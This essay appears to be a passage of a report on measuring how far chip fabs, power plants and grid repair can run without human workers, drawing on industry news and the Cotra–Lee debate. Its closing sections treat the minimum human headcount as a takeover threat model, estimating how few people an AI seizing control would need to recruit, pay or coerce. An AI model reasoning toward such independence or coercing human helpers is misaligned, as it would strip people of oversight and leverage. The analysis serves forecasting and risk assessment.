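The Taiwanese company ASE, which packages and tests chips, shows how little a count of lights-out factories reveals. ASE began investing in them in 2015 and had 25 by 2021, according to Semiconductor Engineering. ASE's *Smart Factories and Automation* gives 36 by 2022. The undated *Smart Manufacturing* page on its website also gives 36, so either the number has levelled off or the company has stopped updating it. *Innovation Service*, part of ASE's report for 2025, uses a different measure, "smart factory" coverage, and puts it at 45% in Taiwan. ASE defines a smart factory as one that uses technologies such as sensors, automation and AI in more than 80% of its sites or production lines, so a factory could qualify with a full shift of workers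 on the floor.

ASE does not appear to publish how long any of these factories has run unattended. Its software predicts which machines are about to fail and alerts maintenance staff, who service them. If those staff walked out, the machines would presumably fail as predicted. ASE also expects its training program to cover 6,662 automation and smart-manufacturing engineers, so it may still depend on people, but in a different way.

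### What a fab can do without people

Fabs automated moving wafers long ago. Wafers travel in sealed boxes, usually 25 to a box, and hoists on ceiling tracks carry the boxes between machines, called tools. Software selects the next tool for each box, checks that the tool is fit to run, and loads the right settings. Other tools measure the results. If one tool has grown a layer slightly too thick, the software can lengthen the etch at the next tool. In a well-automated fab, the software also repeats a suspicious measurement before it holds up the wafers.

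People do much of the maintenance on chipmaking tools. In a plasma etcher, for example, residue builds up on the chamber walls and the plasma wears away parts near the wafer. A technician has to open the chamber, clean it, replace the worn parts, close it, restore the vacuum and run test wafers before production can resume. Shim, of SEMI's Korean office, writes in *SEMI Releases White Paper on PM Automation* that preventive maintenance, the routine work done before a tool fails, still relies heavily on manual work. More than 97% of the logistics for components, such as packaging and transport, was not designed for robots, so people handle the parts for the last stretch to the tool.

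ET News's *삼성 “반도체 공장 무인화”… 로봇팀 꾸렸다* (2026) reports that parts supply and building upkeep also need people. The subfab, a floor beneath the cleanroom, holds the pumps, pipes and gas equipment that serve the tools above. Staff there look after the machinery and the supply of chemicals, some of which are toxic or explosive.

The remaining job is finding out why yield, the share of chips that work, has dropped. The cause might be a worn valve in one tool out of a thousand. Engineers look for it by comparing test results with the history of each wafer and tool, and AI is speeding this up. SK hynix, a South Korean memory chip maker, claims to have cut the time spent on equipment maintenance and defect analysis by more than half, according to The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix to Build 'Autonomous Fab' by 2030*. Faster diagnosis makes engineers more productive, but the fab couldn't run any longer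 without them unless the software can also act on the diagnosis.

### How quickly tools would stop

Fabs already record how long each tool runs between stoppages. The industry's reliability standard, SEMI E10, distinguishes assists, which somebody clears without a real repair, from failures. A fab can work out the mean time between assists, between failures, or between interrupts of either kind. All three overstate how long a tool could run alone, because they leave out planned stoppages such as preventive maintenance. For this indicator, a chipmaker would need the mean time between all human interventions, planned or unplanned. Chipmakers seldom publish such figures, so the ones below are invented.

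Suppose a fab has 1,000 tools, and each needs a person on average every 500 hours, at random. In normal times, technicians deal with two tools an hour. If they all leave, the expected share of tools still running after t hours is

e^(−t/500).

After 72 hours this comes to 86.6%, so about 134 tools have stopped. About 285 have stopped after a week, and about 763 after 30 days.

Output could fall much further than the number of working tools, because every wafer has to go through every step. If each step had many tools and some spare capacity, losing 134 tools might hardly matter at first. But if 20 of the steps depend on a single tool each, the chance that all 20 tools are still running after 72 hours is 0.866²⁰, or about 6%. There is about a 94% chance that at least one of those steps has stopped, and no more wafers can get past it.

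If a step is blocked during an unattended run, the fab could keep finishing wafers already past that step, perhaps for weeks, since a wafer typically spends two or three months in an advanced fab. Shipments would therefore be a misleading measure of output during the run. A better measure is the number of processing steps the fab completes on wafers that later pass their tests.

By the same formula, keeping 90% of tools running for 72 hours would require a mean time between interventions of roughly 680 hours. Keeping them running for 30 days would require about 6,800 hours, or more than nine months. Better sensors might lengthen the interval somewhat, but monitoring doesn't stop chambers from getting dirty, so a tenfold increase probably requires robots that can clean the chambers or tools that need much less cleaning.

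### Robots for maintenance and inspection

Some robots already do this kind of work. *Lam Research Introduces Dextro* (Price, 2024) describes a mobile robot arm from the toolmaker Lam Research that cleans etch chambers and replaces parts that wear out. Dextro may well do the job faster and more cleanly than a technician working by hand, but a human operator controls it, so the fab would get no extra unattended hours.

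GlobalFoundries, an American chipmaker, uses Boston Dynamics' four-legged Spot robots for inspection. Two of them have patrolled the subfab of its Singapore plant since April 2026, covering about 900 kilometers and making more than 90,000 inspections with a 99% mission success rate, according to The Korea Daily's *Boston Dynamics Atlas* (2026). Spot walks among pumps, motors and compressed-gas equipment, reading gauges and measuring temperatures (iNews24, 2026). It can detect an overheating pump, but a person has to replace the pump. Still, a fab can't run unattended for long if somebody has to walk round the subfab every few hours, and Spot could remove that limit.

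GlobalFoundries will also test Atlas, Boston Dynamics' humanoid robot, from early 2027. The test is partly to find out which fab tasks a humanoid could do, so Atlas is presumably some way from doing useful work there.

Samsung's chip division has set up a robotics team to take over the remaining manual work in its fabs. ET News reports that the division intends to choose outside robotics companies by the end of 2026, evaluate their technology in 2027 and put robots into fabs from 2028. Preventive maintenance is likely to be the first target, according to *Samsung builds fab robot team, targets chip equipment maintenance* (Wang, 2026).

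The white paper that Shim describes draws on a survey of 79 people at companies including Intel, Samsung and SK hynix. On average, they expected automating preventive maintenance to take 8.23 years, and about half said ten, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Semiconductor Industry*. According to a session description for the trade show SEMICON Korea, current efforts are isolated pilot projects.

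SEMI blames the delay on a lack of common standards, not on the technology. Toolmakers lay out their machines and name their data differently, so a robot that works on one tool may be useless on the next. This is plausible, but SEMI exists partly to write standards and could be expected to see the problem that way. Microsoft's robot sometimes failed to reseat a transceiver, which suggests that even standard parts are still difficult for robots to handle. The standards are also at an early stage. In May 2026, a SEMI committee in Japan was proposing to write a guide to how maintenance robots should communicate (*Standards New Activity Report Form (SNARF)*).

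### The targets for 2030

Samsung is widely believed to be aiming for chip fabs with no people in them by 2030. Many English-speaking readers got the claim from Shilov's *Samsung plans to eliminate humans from its chip fabs by 2030*, which relayed a DigiTimes report that itself cited ET News. Shilov links the aim to new sensors that check whether the plasma in a tool is uniform, and puts Samsung's spending on such projects at tens of millions of won, which is only tens of thousands of dollars. The low figure may be a translation error, but it is still a reason to be careful with the rest of this third-hand report.

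Samsung (2026) plans to turn all its manufacturing, including phones and appliances as well as chips, into "AI-Driven Factories" by 2030. AI agents would help run production, quality control and logistics, and humanoid robots would be introduced in stages, according to Digital Today's *Samsung Electronics to push shift to AI-driven autonomous factories by 2030*. Samsung describes these factories as autonomous, meaning that AI makes the decisions on site, so they could still have maintenance crews.

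Samsung's chip division presented its own version of an autonomous fab at an Nvidia conference in March 2026. The Asia Business Daily's *Samsung Announces 'Autonomous Fab' with Humanoids* (2026) describes a video in which a wheeled robot carries parts to a tool showing signs of trouble, and a humanoid robot takes the parts and inspects the tool. Yongho Song, who heads the division's AI center, said such a system cuts the time to restore production to about a third. If people still did part of each repair, faster recovery would raise output without increasing the hours the fab could run unattended.

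In *Samsung Bets On Unmanned Fabs By 2030 To Break Its Union's Leverage*, Saleem presents Samsung's unmanned fab program as a response to the 2026 pay dispute. That is Saleem's interpretation, and reports of the 2030 aim predate the dispute. But the program would increase Samsung's bargaining power whatever its motive. Saleem also describes a platform through which Samsung shares live data from its tools with about 60 partners, mostly equipment suppliers, so their engineers can diagnose faults remotely. This could make a local strike less effective, but the fab would still need the suppliers' engineers.

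SK hynix, too, wants an autonomous fab by 2030. Doh Seung-yong, its head of digital transformation, told the Nvidia conference that this was because demand for AI chips was growing faster than companies could build fabs, so SK hynix also had to get more from the fabs it had (The Korea Times (2026)). TrendForce reports that SK hynix is testing AI agents on production equipment and judges the staff who approve new equipment partly on whether they get AI software working.

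None of this commits either company to running a fab with no staff inside. If Samsung's robots start work in 2028, they would have about two years to take over the maintenance of extremely complicated machines by 2030, and the average answer in SEMI's survey points to a date well after that. Both companies could plausibly announce autonomous fabs in 2030 while technicians still work in them every night.

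### Power plants with nobody on site

Power plants run unattended much more than chip fabs do. Solar farms, wind farms, battery sites and many hydroelectric stations have no permanent staff and can go days or weeks between visits. Smaller gas turbines that run only when demand is high often start on a remote command. Large gas and coal plants generally keep a crew on shift, and coal plants also need people to handle fuel and ash. US rules require licensed operators at a nuclear reactor's controls whenever it is running.

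A plant with no staff on site may still have people operating it remotely. If a wind turbine shuts itself down after a fault and an operator 500 miles away restarts it, the turbine still needed a person. The unattended run continues only if the turbine's own software does the restart. Owners could find a plant's longest unattended run without a trial by searching their logs for the longest stretch with no site visits or remote commands. They would then need to compare output over that stretch with what the weather and demand would have allowed.

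When a wind turbine has a fault that a restart can't fix, technicians have to travel to it, by boat if it is at sea. Replacing a gearbox also takes a crane and its crew. Major repairs to a large gas turbine often require specialists from its manufacturer, so a lot of electricity might depend on a few hundred people.

A wind farm also loses output more gradually than a fab. Suppose it has 100 turbines that each need a visit three times a year on average. With no visits, about 2 would have stopped after 72 hours, 22 after 30 days and 95 after a year. The turbines run independently, so each stoppage cuts output by about 1%, whereas one stopped tool can halt a whole fab. The main exception is equipment that all the turbines share, such as the transformer that connects them to the grid.

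An AI company could reduce its dependence on power-plant workers without any new robots by buying electricity from solar farms and batteries instead of a coal plant. It would still depend on the people who make replacement panels and batteries, though their absence would take years to matter.

Zero unattended hours at a reactor doesn't mean the same thing as zero at a fab, because the law requires reactor operators to be present even though the reactor might run for some time without them. If a regulator relaxed the rule, unattended hours could jump without any change in the machinery. Anyone comparing sites should therefore note whether the limit is technical or legal.

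### Whether AI could learn what fab workers know

A fab with robots as dexterous as its technicians might still stop because nobody had taught the robots what the technicians know. Much of this knowledge is tacit, and the technicians have never written it down. That is why Lee thinks restarting the fabs might take decades if everyone who worked in them vanished.

In her debate with Lee, Cotra replied that companies will already have trained AI systems on this knowledge because doing so is profitable. She also argued that more capable systems could manage without it, using textbooks and trial and error.

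Lee questioned how strong the profit motive is. Replacing the workers would save their salaries, but he doubted that a fab would run much faster without them. Cotra answered that the pressure comes from the need for more fabs, since AI companies already want more chips than the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC can make. Lee agreed that building more fabs would be profitable, but suggested that the obstacle might be moving Taiwanese expertise to places like the US rather than physical work. SK hynix's reasons for wanting an autonomous fab support Cotra on the motive, but they don't show which part of the work is hardest to automate.

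The companies have also begun to do what Cotra's first reply predicts. SK hynix says its AI draws on engineers' judgment and expertise, and Samsung's platform feeds data from its tools into an AI model. Maintenance knowledge may be the hardest to collect, though. The Asia Business Daily reports that procedures and data formats differ between companies, and that workers still record much of the information by hand. An AI system can't learn a technique that a technician never wrote down unless someone films the technician or the system works alongside them.

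Trial and error is difficult in a fab because some mistakes take a long time to show. If it takes ten weeks to find out whether a change worked, an AI system testing one change at a time could make about five attempts a year. But it could test many changes at once on different wafers, and measurements inside the fab catch many mistakes within hours. Cotra's second reply therefore seems strongest for faults that show up immediately, and weaker for slow losses of yield that only the final tests reveal.

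A short unattended run would hardly test either reply. Suppose a fault that only an expert can fix occurs in each tool once every ten years on average. A fab with 1,000 tools would have about 100 such faults a year, which averages to fewer than one in a 72-hour run and about eight in a 30-day run.

### Emptying a fab on purpose

The best evidence would come from a trial in which a chipmaker cleared the building, kept a crew outside in case of danger, and forbade anyone to send commands. An auditor would choose the starting date at short notice, because a company that knew the date could service every tool the day before to reduce early stoppages. The trial would end when output fell below an agreed share of normal. The company would then publish how long that took, what had stopped, and which faults the machines had fixed themselves.

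Chipmakers have little reason to test how long a fab can run unattended. If a fab produces $20 million of chips a day and its tools stop at the rate in the earlier example, a 72-hour trial would cost about $4 million, even if output fell only in proportion to the number of working tools. It could cost far more if a single production step were blocked. A leak of toxic gas could injure people nearby. Whatever the result, the union would also learn how much the company needed its members.

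Strikes might also incidentally show how long a plant can run unattended, but courts can prevent that. Before a strike that Samsung's unions planned for 2026, the company asked a South Korean court to forbid some kinds of disruption, citing among other things the hazardous chemicals on its production lines (Financial News, 2026). The court partly agreed. It ordered that work to protect the equipment and keep wafers from deteriorating continue at normal levels during a strike, on weekends as well as weekdays (Financial News, 2026). One lawyer thought this effectively banned the strike, given how a fab works. The more damage a walkout would do to a fab, the more physical leverage workers have, but the stronger the employer's case for a court order that stops them from using it.

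Such cases could still provide useful data. Financial News notes that the court required "usual" staffing without setting a number of essential workers, which a former judge thought could lead to further disputes. If courts made companies state how many people a fab needs to stay safe, and for which jobs, anyone could see whether the number fell from one dispute to the next. Companies would have a reason to exaggerate, since a longer list would leave fewer people free to strike, so a fall would be stronger evidence that fabs need fewer people.

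### How much a record would prove

Unattended hours track removal loss more directly than robots' share of technician work or robots produced per worker, because they measure what a site produces without its people. But they measure this only for the length of the run, and only while people elsewhere keep working. A fab that ran unattended for a month would show that it could do without its own technicians for that long, but it would still need the people who make its spare parts and purify its chemicals.

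Outsiders can't see records of unattended operating hours today, but they could track night-shift staffing. If a company trusted a fab to run alone for eight hours, it would have little reason to pay technicians to work overnight, and the change would show up in job advertisements and union agreements. This would probably happen long before the fab could run alone for a month, so it might be an early warning. Staffing at power plants is a weaker sign for AI as a whole, since many plants lost their permanent staff years ago and fabs stayed as dependent on people as before.

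The easiest way to inflate a record of unattended hours is to loosen the definition, for instance by not counting remote commands as human intervention or by requiring only a very low share of output. A company that feared regulation could shorten its record by sending in a technician every few hours to touch the equipment. Comparing door records with the tools' own logs would expose some of this manipulation.

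A fab depends on its current technicians until it can run unattended for longer than it takes to replace them. If training new ones takes six months, a fab that has run alone for 72 hours still depends on them, but one that has run alone for seven months does not. Somewhere between those two durations, supplies start to matter more than maintenance, because the fab will run out of chemicals or spare parts however good its robots are. Automation could even shorten the time a fab can run without deliveries. SK hynix expects better robots and logistics to let it hold about 30% fewer parts in stock, which saves money but leaves less to use if deliveries stop.

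## Repair of power lines and substations without crews

A fab with full shelves of spare parts still stops if it loses its electricity for long. Storms, trees, animals and old age damage the grid all the time, and people go out in trucks to mend it. The fourth indicator is the share of damaged grid equipment that machines return to service with no person at the site. Each repair counts in proportion to the crew hours it would normally take, meaning the number of workers multiplied by the time they spend, including the drive:

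share = crew hours for repairs finished with nobody at the site / crew hours for all repairs.

Under this definition, a repair counts even if someone steers the robot from an office. Utilities should report steered repairs separately because the operator could refuse to work. These repairs still matter for leverage because an operator hundreds of miles away could stand in for a striking local crew, which shortens replacement time.

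### Restoring power without repairing anything

News reports about "self-healing" grids tend to mix up detecting a fault, sending power around it, inspecting equipment and repairing it, although only automated repair replaces the crew.

Suppose a local line serves 1,000 customers in five sections of 200, with a switch between each section and the next. A tree snaps the wire in the third section, and a circuit breaker at the substation cuts off the whole line. Sensors show which section has the fault, and software opens the switches at both ends. The breaker then closes, which restores power to the first two sections, and another switch connects the last two to a neighboring line. Within about a minute, 800 customers have power again. The other 200 have to wait for a crew to repair the fallen wire.

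If a utility has 1,000 such faults a year and automatic switching restores most customers in 600 of them, it can report that it restores power automatically 60% of the time. But people still have to mend every broken part, so the repair indicator is zero. (Neither figure should include faults that clear themselves, as when a branch brushes a wire and falls away.)

Automatic switching also relies on spare routes, which run out if nobody makes repairs. Suppose two separate lines feed a data center, and each suffers lasting damage once every two years on average. If crews repair each line within eight hours, both will be out at the same time about once in 2,200 years. If nobody repairs them, there is about a 15% chance that both will be out within a year, and a 60% chance within three. The 2,200-year figure is too optimistic because one storm can bring down both lines, but most of the protection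 from having a second line still depends on crews repairing whichever line fails first.

### Inspection by drone and robot

Machines have taken over much more of the inspection. Drones and robots now routinely inspect China's grid, according to the Chinese Academy of Engineering (2025). In Hunan province, drones fly preset routes along every line of 35 kilovolts and above, and Hunan Daily's *国网湖南电力建设坚强智慧电网* (2026) reports that they are more than five times as efficient as people. People's Daily Online's *Snake-like robot crawls along power lines to inspect safety* (2026) describes a robot in Kunming that crawls along the wire and gets past obstacles by itself.

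Some of these machines do jobs that used to require a worker to climb. A robot from the China Electric Power Research Institute looks for failed insulators, the ceramic pieces that keep a live wire from touching its tower. It checks a string of 35 on a 500-kilovolt line in six minutes, as 华 (2026) reports in *输电线路零值绝缘子智能化诊断机器人制成*. Somebody still has to replace any bad insulators it finds. Better inspection may give crews more work at first by finding defects that nobody knew about, though it should prevent some breakdowns later.

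The US seems to be behind China here. *A Roadmap for Climate-Relevant Robotics Research* (2025) says the country has 6.3 million miles of local distribution lines, and that surveys of nearby trees are so expensive that utilities do them only once every few years. It also describes drone inspection as largely manual, with a pilot driving to each site, but its source for this is from 2020, so practice may have changed.

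### What a storm repair involves

After a storm, a crew first has to reach the damage, which can mean cutting through fallen trees or waiting for a flooded road to drain. The workers make sure the line is dead and connect it to the ground, so that a mistake elsewhere can't electrocute them. They clear the trees off the wire. If a pole has snapped, they dig a hole, stand a new pole in it and fit the crossarm and insulators. Then they pull the wire back up, splice the broken ends and, if necessary, hang a new transformer.

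Machines can do parts of the repair work. Staff at a control center in Hunan can operate substation switches remotely. *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* (2026) cites a robot that successfully hung and removed grounding rods in 19 of 20 trials. Robots can also trim branches and join wires, at least when the pole is standing and the wire is in place.

The heavy and improvised steps are much further from automation. Trucks with augers and cranes do the lifting, but a person operates them and decides where the new pole can go. State Grid, China's largest grid operator, uses robots in Quanzhou that can lift 20 kilograms with each arm, but a pole-mounted transformer often weighs several hundred kilograms. A large substation transformer can weigh hundreds of tonnes and may take more than a year to replace, mostly because of the wait for a factory to build a new one.

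As with data-center repairs, weighting by hours stops quick jobs, such as replacing an insulator, from dominating the indicator. A robot that did every step of replacing a pole except digging the hole would add nothing to it. That seems right, because the customers would still have no power.

### Robots on live wires

Robots that physically work on power lines are most visible in China, where utilities use them on wires that are still carrying power. This live-line work spares customers an outage but is dangerous for human workers.

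A December 2026 job in Xingan county, Jiangxi, shows how robots and crews divide the work. A lift raised a two-armed robot to the wire in an insulated bucket. The robot found the wire with its cameras, then clamped, aligned, tightened and locked a grounding ring, a fitting where crews can later attach a safety connection. According to Science and Technology Daily's *智能机器人助力江西新干冬季保供* (2026), people controlled the whole process remotely from the ground. The crew then moved the robot to another pole and used it to install a device that keeps birds away. The local utility has done 177 jobs with such robots.

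Other Chinese utilities describe similar arrangements:

| Place and date | What the robot did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Tianshui, January 2026 | Stripped insulation and fitted grounding rings | Controlled it remotely |
| Beijing, June 2026 | Connected a wire in 8 minutes | Assembled the robot and handed it the wire |
| Quanzhou, July 2026 | Two robots connected a new switch 15 meters up | Steered both robots |

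The Tianshui account is from China Daily's *Live-line work robot debuts in Tianshui, Gansu* (2026), and the Beijing one is from 李 (2026), *太高效了！智能机器人8分钟完成电力作业*. The third is from a utility, State Grid Quanzhou (2026), which says in *双机器人“云端”协同* that its robots can do 22 kinds of task and that using two at once took 30% less time. Nearly all these accounts rely on the utilities, which have little reason to publicise failures. The utilities do seem candid about the people on the ground, since keeping workers safe is the robots' main selling point.

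All of this was planned work, so none of it would count as repair. The new switch in Quanzhou, for example, divides the line into smaller sections, so a future fault will cut off fewer customers, but a crew will still have to go out and repair it.

Robots have also made some real repairs. In July 2025 a drone and a robot mended a broken ground wire on a 500-kilovolt line near Huai'an. Without them, the job would have required an outage, a climb and up to six hours' work. A technician operated the robot remotely, according to CRI's *State Grid Huai’an* (2025). A month later, staff in Zhenjiang used a robot to replace a damaged insulator in 20 minutes. China Daily's *State Grid Zhenjiang Power Supply Company deploys robot for live-line repair* (2025) says this robot can find the wires and plan its own movements. But staff brought it to the site, so the repair would still score zero.

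### How many there are

Yijiahe, a Chinese company that makes many of these robots, says its earlier models have completed more than 80,000 tasks across 19 provinces and municipalities in six years, as Gasgoo's *YIJIAHE, Huawei Cloud Launch Z200Pro Live-Line Distribution Network Robot* (2026) reports. Hunan Daily reports roughly 90,000 live-line jobs a year in Hunan alone, so Yijiahe's robots, at about 13,000 tasks a year, would have done only about 15% of that province's jobs even if they had all worked there. Other companies make live-line robots too, and the two sources may count jobs differently, but people evidently still do most of this work.

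Yijiahe (亿嘉和) sold 20 "operating robots" in 2023, 43 in 2024 and 91 in 2025, according to its filing to the Shanghai stock exchange, *关于上海证券交易所对公司2025年年度报告信息披露监管问询函的回复公告* (2026). The category includes live-line robots and perhaps others. The average price in 2025 was about 2 million yuan ($280,000).

State Grid reportedly planned to buy far more robots in 2026, about 8,500 for 6.8 billion yuan (roughly $940 million). *China's power grids gear up for large-scale robot rollout* (Li) attributes the plan to unnamed people familiar with it. The South China Morning Post also covered it (Yang, *China plans to invest billions on a robot army*). More than half of the robots, 5,000, would be four-legged machines that only inspect. Another 3,000 would be two-armed robots for handling equipment and responding to faults, and 500 would be humanoids for live-line work. The budget for the two-armed robots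 is 600,000 yuan each, less than a third of Yijiahe's average price, which suggests simpler machines or a steep discount.

According to Li, the plan also calls for robot "penetration" in key regions to pass 80% in 2027. It isn't clear what this is a percentage of. If it's the share of substations with a robot on patrol, it could reach 100% without removing any repair crews.

Substations should be easier for robots than lines, since they are fenced, mapped and mostly flat. A 2020 count by CIGRE, an international body of grid engineers, found more than 1,000 outdoor patrol robots at work in substations worldwide. But *Humanoid robots for safety-critical electrical switching* notes that robots that physically act on the equipment are less common. Its examples include one that operates buttons, knobs and sliding switchgear on its own, and a Unitree humanoid that a person steers to flip breakers.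 The paper contributes a safety filter that keeps a steered humanoid's tool away from the switch next to its target. Replacing a failed breaker is a much bigger job than operating a working one, though robots are starting to help with parts of such work. At a substation in Zhenjiang, a robot stripped, welded and checked cables during a renovation, according to China Daily's *'Black technology' ensures power grid security during peak summer period* (2025).

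Remote-controlled line work predates the recent Chinese publicity. The Japanese utility Kyushu Electric was developing live-line manipulators by the early 1990s. Hydro-Québec's LineScout, from the 2000s, crawls along live transmission lines and can tighten bolts or patch broken strands while an operator controls it from the ground. In the US, line workers use remotely operated arms on trucks to hold live wires out of the way while they replace a pole. None of these machines replaced the crew. That history fits Lee's view that physical technology spreads slowly even after it works, although the older machines couldn't find a wire or plan a movement on their own.

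Yijiahe's new Z200Pro can do both, and the company hopes that teams of robots will eventually respond to faults on their own. If the robots' handling skills keep improving, people will be left with driving the truck, setting up and dealing with surprises. The indicator would stay at zero until trucks could drive and set up by themselves, and then it might rise suddenly. Crew hours per repair would be a better early sign. If a job that used to take four people three hours now takes two people one hour, crew hours have fallen from 12 to 2 while the indicator is still zero.

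### What utilities publish

Utilities publish a lot of data on outages. State Grid's *社会责任报告* (2026) gives an overall supply reliability of 99.936% for 2025, or about 5.6 hours without power per customer. In Hunan, the average customer's time without power fell 43% from 2023 to 2025. US utilities report how often customers lose power and for how long, usually both including and excluding major storms.

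These figures measure service to customers, and more switching, more drones or more human crews could improve any of the figures. The usual American standard also excludes interruptions of five minutes or less. If software restores power to 800 customers within a minute, their outage drops out of the main statistics, even though the crew has the same damage to repair.

Information about labor is patchier. After big storms, US utilities often announce how many line workers they have called in, and they may give regulators detailed crew costs when they ask to recover those costs from customers. Worker-days per pole replaced, compared across similar storms, would give a rough public measure of how much labor repair takes. Utilities don't routinely publish the share of repairs that machines finished without anyone present, perhaps because the share is zero.

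### Generating power on site

An AI company can also depend less on line crews by leaving the grid. Some data centers already have their own gas turbines. A fallen power line miles away wouldn't affect a site that ran entirely on them, but the site would need gas from pipelines that people run and maintain, as well as turbine parts and specialists to fit them. The company would then depend on different workers, who might be fewer and harder to replace.

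Solar panels and batteries also remove the need for a fuel supply. A site that began with enough spare equipment could run for years without anyone replacing failed parts, as long as no component that the whole site depends on broke down. Eventually it would need new equipment from factories that probably still use the grid.

The repair indicator would not change when data centers switch from the grid to their own power. Imagine a country with 100 equally large data centers that all depend on the grid, where people do every grid repair. If 30 of the data centers switch to their own power, a strike by line crews can affect only 70, but the indicator is still zero. It should therefore appear next to the share of AI computing that could run without the grid and how long it could do so. Backup generators that last two days should count for little.

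Leaving the grid is harder for the rest of the AI supply chain than for data centers. A large chip fab uses as much electricity as a small city, and thousands of suppliers make its chemicals and parts. Line crews would keep their leverage over those businesses, and so indirectly over AI, though a halt in chip production might take months to affect data centers.

### Whether grid repair will be automated last

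Grid repair will probably be automated later than data center technician work or robot assembly, because the sites are scattered over millions of miles, the ground is uneven, and fallen trees lie differently each time. A line robot also spends much of its time on a truck, time that a robot in a single data center can spend working.

Storms make the economics of repair robots worse because the work comes in bursts. Suppose a region loses 50 poles in an ordinary week and has robots that can replace 100. If a storm breaks 5,000, the robots can replace only 50 of them a week on top of the ordinary losses, so clearing the backlog would take nearly two years. The utility could buy a hundred times as many robots and leave most of them idle, or borrow some from other regions, as utilities now do with crews. More likely, it would keep calling in human crews. Line crews could therefore have a great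 deal of leverage after a hurricane even if they have little in an ordinary week.

On the other hand, grid operators have money and a strong safety reason to use robots. State Grid plans to invest 4 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, and one buyer of that size can order the same robot for 26 provincial-level regions. An industry source told Li that the grid's controlled environment, demand for labor and ample funding make it well suited to robots. That seems right for substations and routine jobs on standing poles, but much less so for repairs on a hillside after an ice storm. Robots could also learn from their mistakes faster in line repair than in fab maintenance, because a bad splice is usually easier to detect early than a slight loss of yield. The rest of the supply chain doesn't have to wait for storm repair if enough of it can generate its own power.

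Routine live-line work may well be automated before the cleaning of etch chambers in fabs, and storm repair after both. Mines might be automated later still. Utilities should report ordinary faults and storm damage separately, because a single average would hide a gap that could last for decades.

### How useful the indicator would be

The repair share tracks removal loss better than any outage statistic, because it excludes rerouting and inspection. Its main weakness, besides on-site power, is that crew hours don't reflect what the equipment supplies. For example, ten hours on a line to three farms count as much as ten hours on a substation that feeds a gigawatt of AI chips. Regulators could fix this by asking for a separate figure for equipment that serves data centers and fabs.

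Governments are in a good position to ask utilities who or what made each repair, because most utilities are state-owned or closely regulated. Utilities already keep records of each outage, so adding this detail would be a small change. Outsiders could therefore potentially observe this indicator more easily than technician work inside a private data center. It would probably come too late as a warning, since people could lose leverage over chips and data centers before robots first set a utility pole unaided. Crew hours per repair should start falling years earlier.

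A utility that wanted to look advanced could count automatic switching as repair, or report that nobody was on site when the operator was in a van across the road. One that wanted to avoid attention could send a person to watch every job so that none counted as crewless. Vehicle tracking and the robots' control logs would reveal most of this.

The natural threshold is the point at which machines can repair the grid as fast as it breaks, averaged over enough years to include some bad storms. If repairs were slower than that, damage would accumulate after the crews left, and backup routes for power would fail one after another. Machines that kept up could keep the grid running until wire, poles or transformers ran out, and the largest transformers might run out soon.

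## How many people the AI supply chain needs

Replacement poles and transformers come from forests, mines and factories that none of the four indicators covers. In Cotra and Lee's debate, Cotra proposed a research project that would include them. Researchers would map everything that goes into producing and running AI, recording what people and robots each do at every stage. They could then estimate how many people could die today without affecting the AI systems, and track how that number changed.

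The headcount is the smallest number of people AI would need to keep running. Cotra guesses that it is now tens of millions, and Lee didn't object. She wants to know whether it is as low as a million, 100,000, 10,000 or 1,000, because at the low end an AI system trying to take over would need help from only a few people, who might give it willingly or under coercion.

Suppose one adult in 10,000 would knowingly help. That is about 600,000 people worldwide. If the AI supply chain needs 30 million people, this is far too few, but if it needs only 1,000, this is 600 times as many as necessary. Paying 1,000 people $1 million each per year would cost $1 billion, which a large company could afford. Paying 30 million people that much would cost roughly a quarter of world GDP.

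The last few essential workers might have a lot of leverage for a while, but they would also be easier to threaten, guard or buy off.

### Lee's case for a larger number

Cotra asked Lee whether millions of robots might sustain AI with only thousands of people helping. Lee said no, citing mining, logging, climbing telephone poles to replace fiber-optic cables and moving through crawl spaces to connect them. Even if people did only 1% of each task, he argued, the places are too far apart for one group to cover them all. He first suggested tens of millions of people would be needed, then said he didn't know whether it was millions, tens of millions or hundreds of millions.

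Chipmaking relies on supplies from several countries. The Society for Linguistic Anthropology's *Pay No Attention to Those Engineers Behind the Curtain* (2025) mentions that TSMC uses diamond saws from Japan, sand from Brazil and North Carolina, and lithography machines from a single Dutch company.

It takes about five employees to keep one person on call at a site around the clock, allowing for shifts, holidays and illness. If the supply chain had 100,000 sites and each needed one person on call, the headcount would be 500,000. Reaching 30 million would take six million such sites, or 300 employees at each of the 100,000. Many sites have that many workers today, but it is hard to see why they would still need them if machines did 99% of the work, unless production grew so much that the last 1% was still a lot of work. So the scattering of sites is a good reason to doubt that the headcount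 will soon fall to 1,000, but a weaker reason to expect it to stay in the tens of millions.

In 2010 the science fiction writer Charles Stross estimated that sustaining technological civilisation as a whole would take at least 100 million people, in a post quoted by Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*. His upper bound for the minimum was about a billion, roughly the population of North America, the EU, Japan, Taiwan and China's industrial zones, according to Marginal Revolution's *How many people are needed to maintain current living standards?* (2010). Quiggin (2025), in *A billion people would be plenty to sustain civilisation*, thinks about 600 million would be enough, though not necessarily the minimum.

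These figures include children, retired people and everyone who keeps them comfortable, so the AI supply chain could presumably run with far fewer people. But its essential workers need others to provide food, housing and medical care. If each depends on two other people, a headcount of 100,000 becomes 300,000. Stross also pointed out that even a specialty with only 500 experts has to train about 20 new ones a year, and somebody has to teach them.

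### Running, replacing and growing

The number of people needed depends on what the AI systems have to keep doing. Keeping today's data centers running takes technicians and power workers. Replacing equipment as it wears out also takes chipmakers, miners and builders, and growth takes more workers of every kind.

FGV Projetos, a Brazilian consultancy, estimated that a 100-megawatt AI data center would create about 12,560 direct and indirect jobs during construction and 1,860 permanent ones, according to *Data Centers* (2026). Suppose a country has ten such sites, and each takes two years to build and lasts 20 years. Running them takes 18,600 people. If the country replaces them as they wear out, one will always be under construction, which takes another 12,560 people. Doubling the number of sites in two years means building ten more at once, which takes another 125,600. The total is then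 156,760, more than eight times the number needed to run the existing sites.

These numbers are only a guide. One of the study's two sponsors was a data-center developer, and developers have reason to favor large job figures. The estimate presumably leaves out most of the people abroad who make the chips. Servers also wear out much sooner than buildings.

Which people to count depends on the scenario. In a month-long walkout, only the people who keep existing systems running matter much. Over several years, the people who make replacements for those systems matter too. Cotra's definition of self-sufficient AI requires growth, although Cotra notes that AI systems could at first grow in number by improving their software so that more copies fit on the same chips. An AI system attempting a takeover might need fewer people than any steady-state count suggests, because it would need them only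 until robots could do their jobs, and it could let chip production stop for a while.

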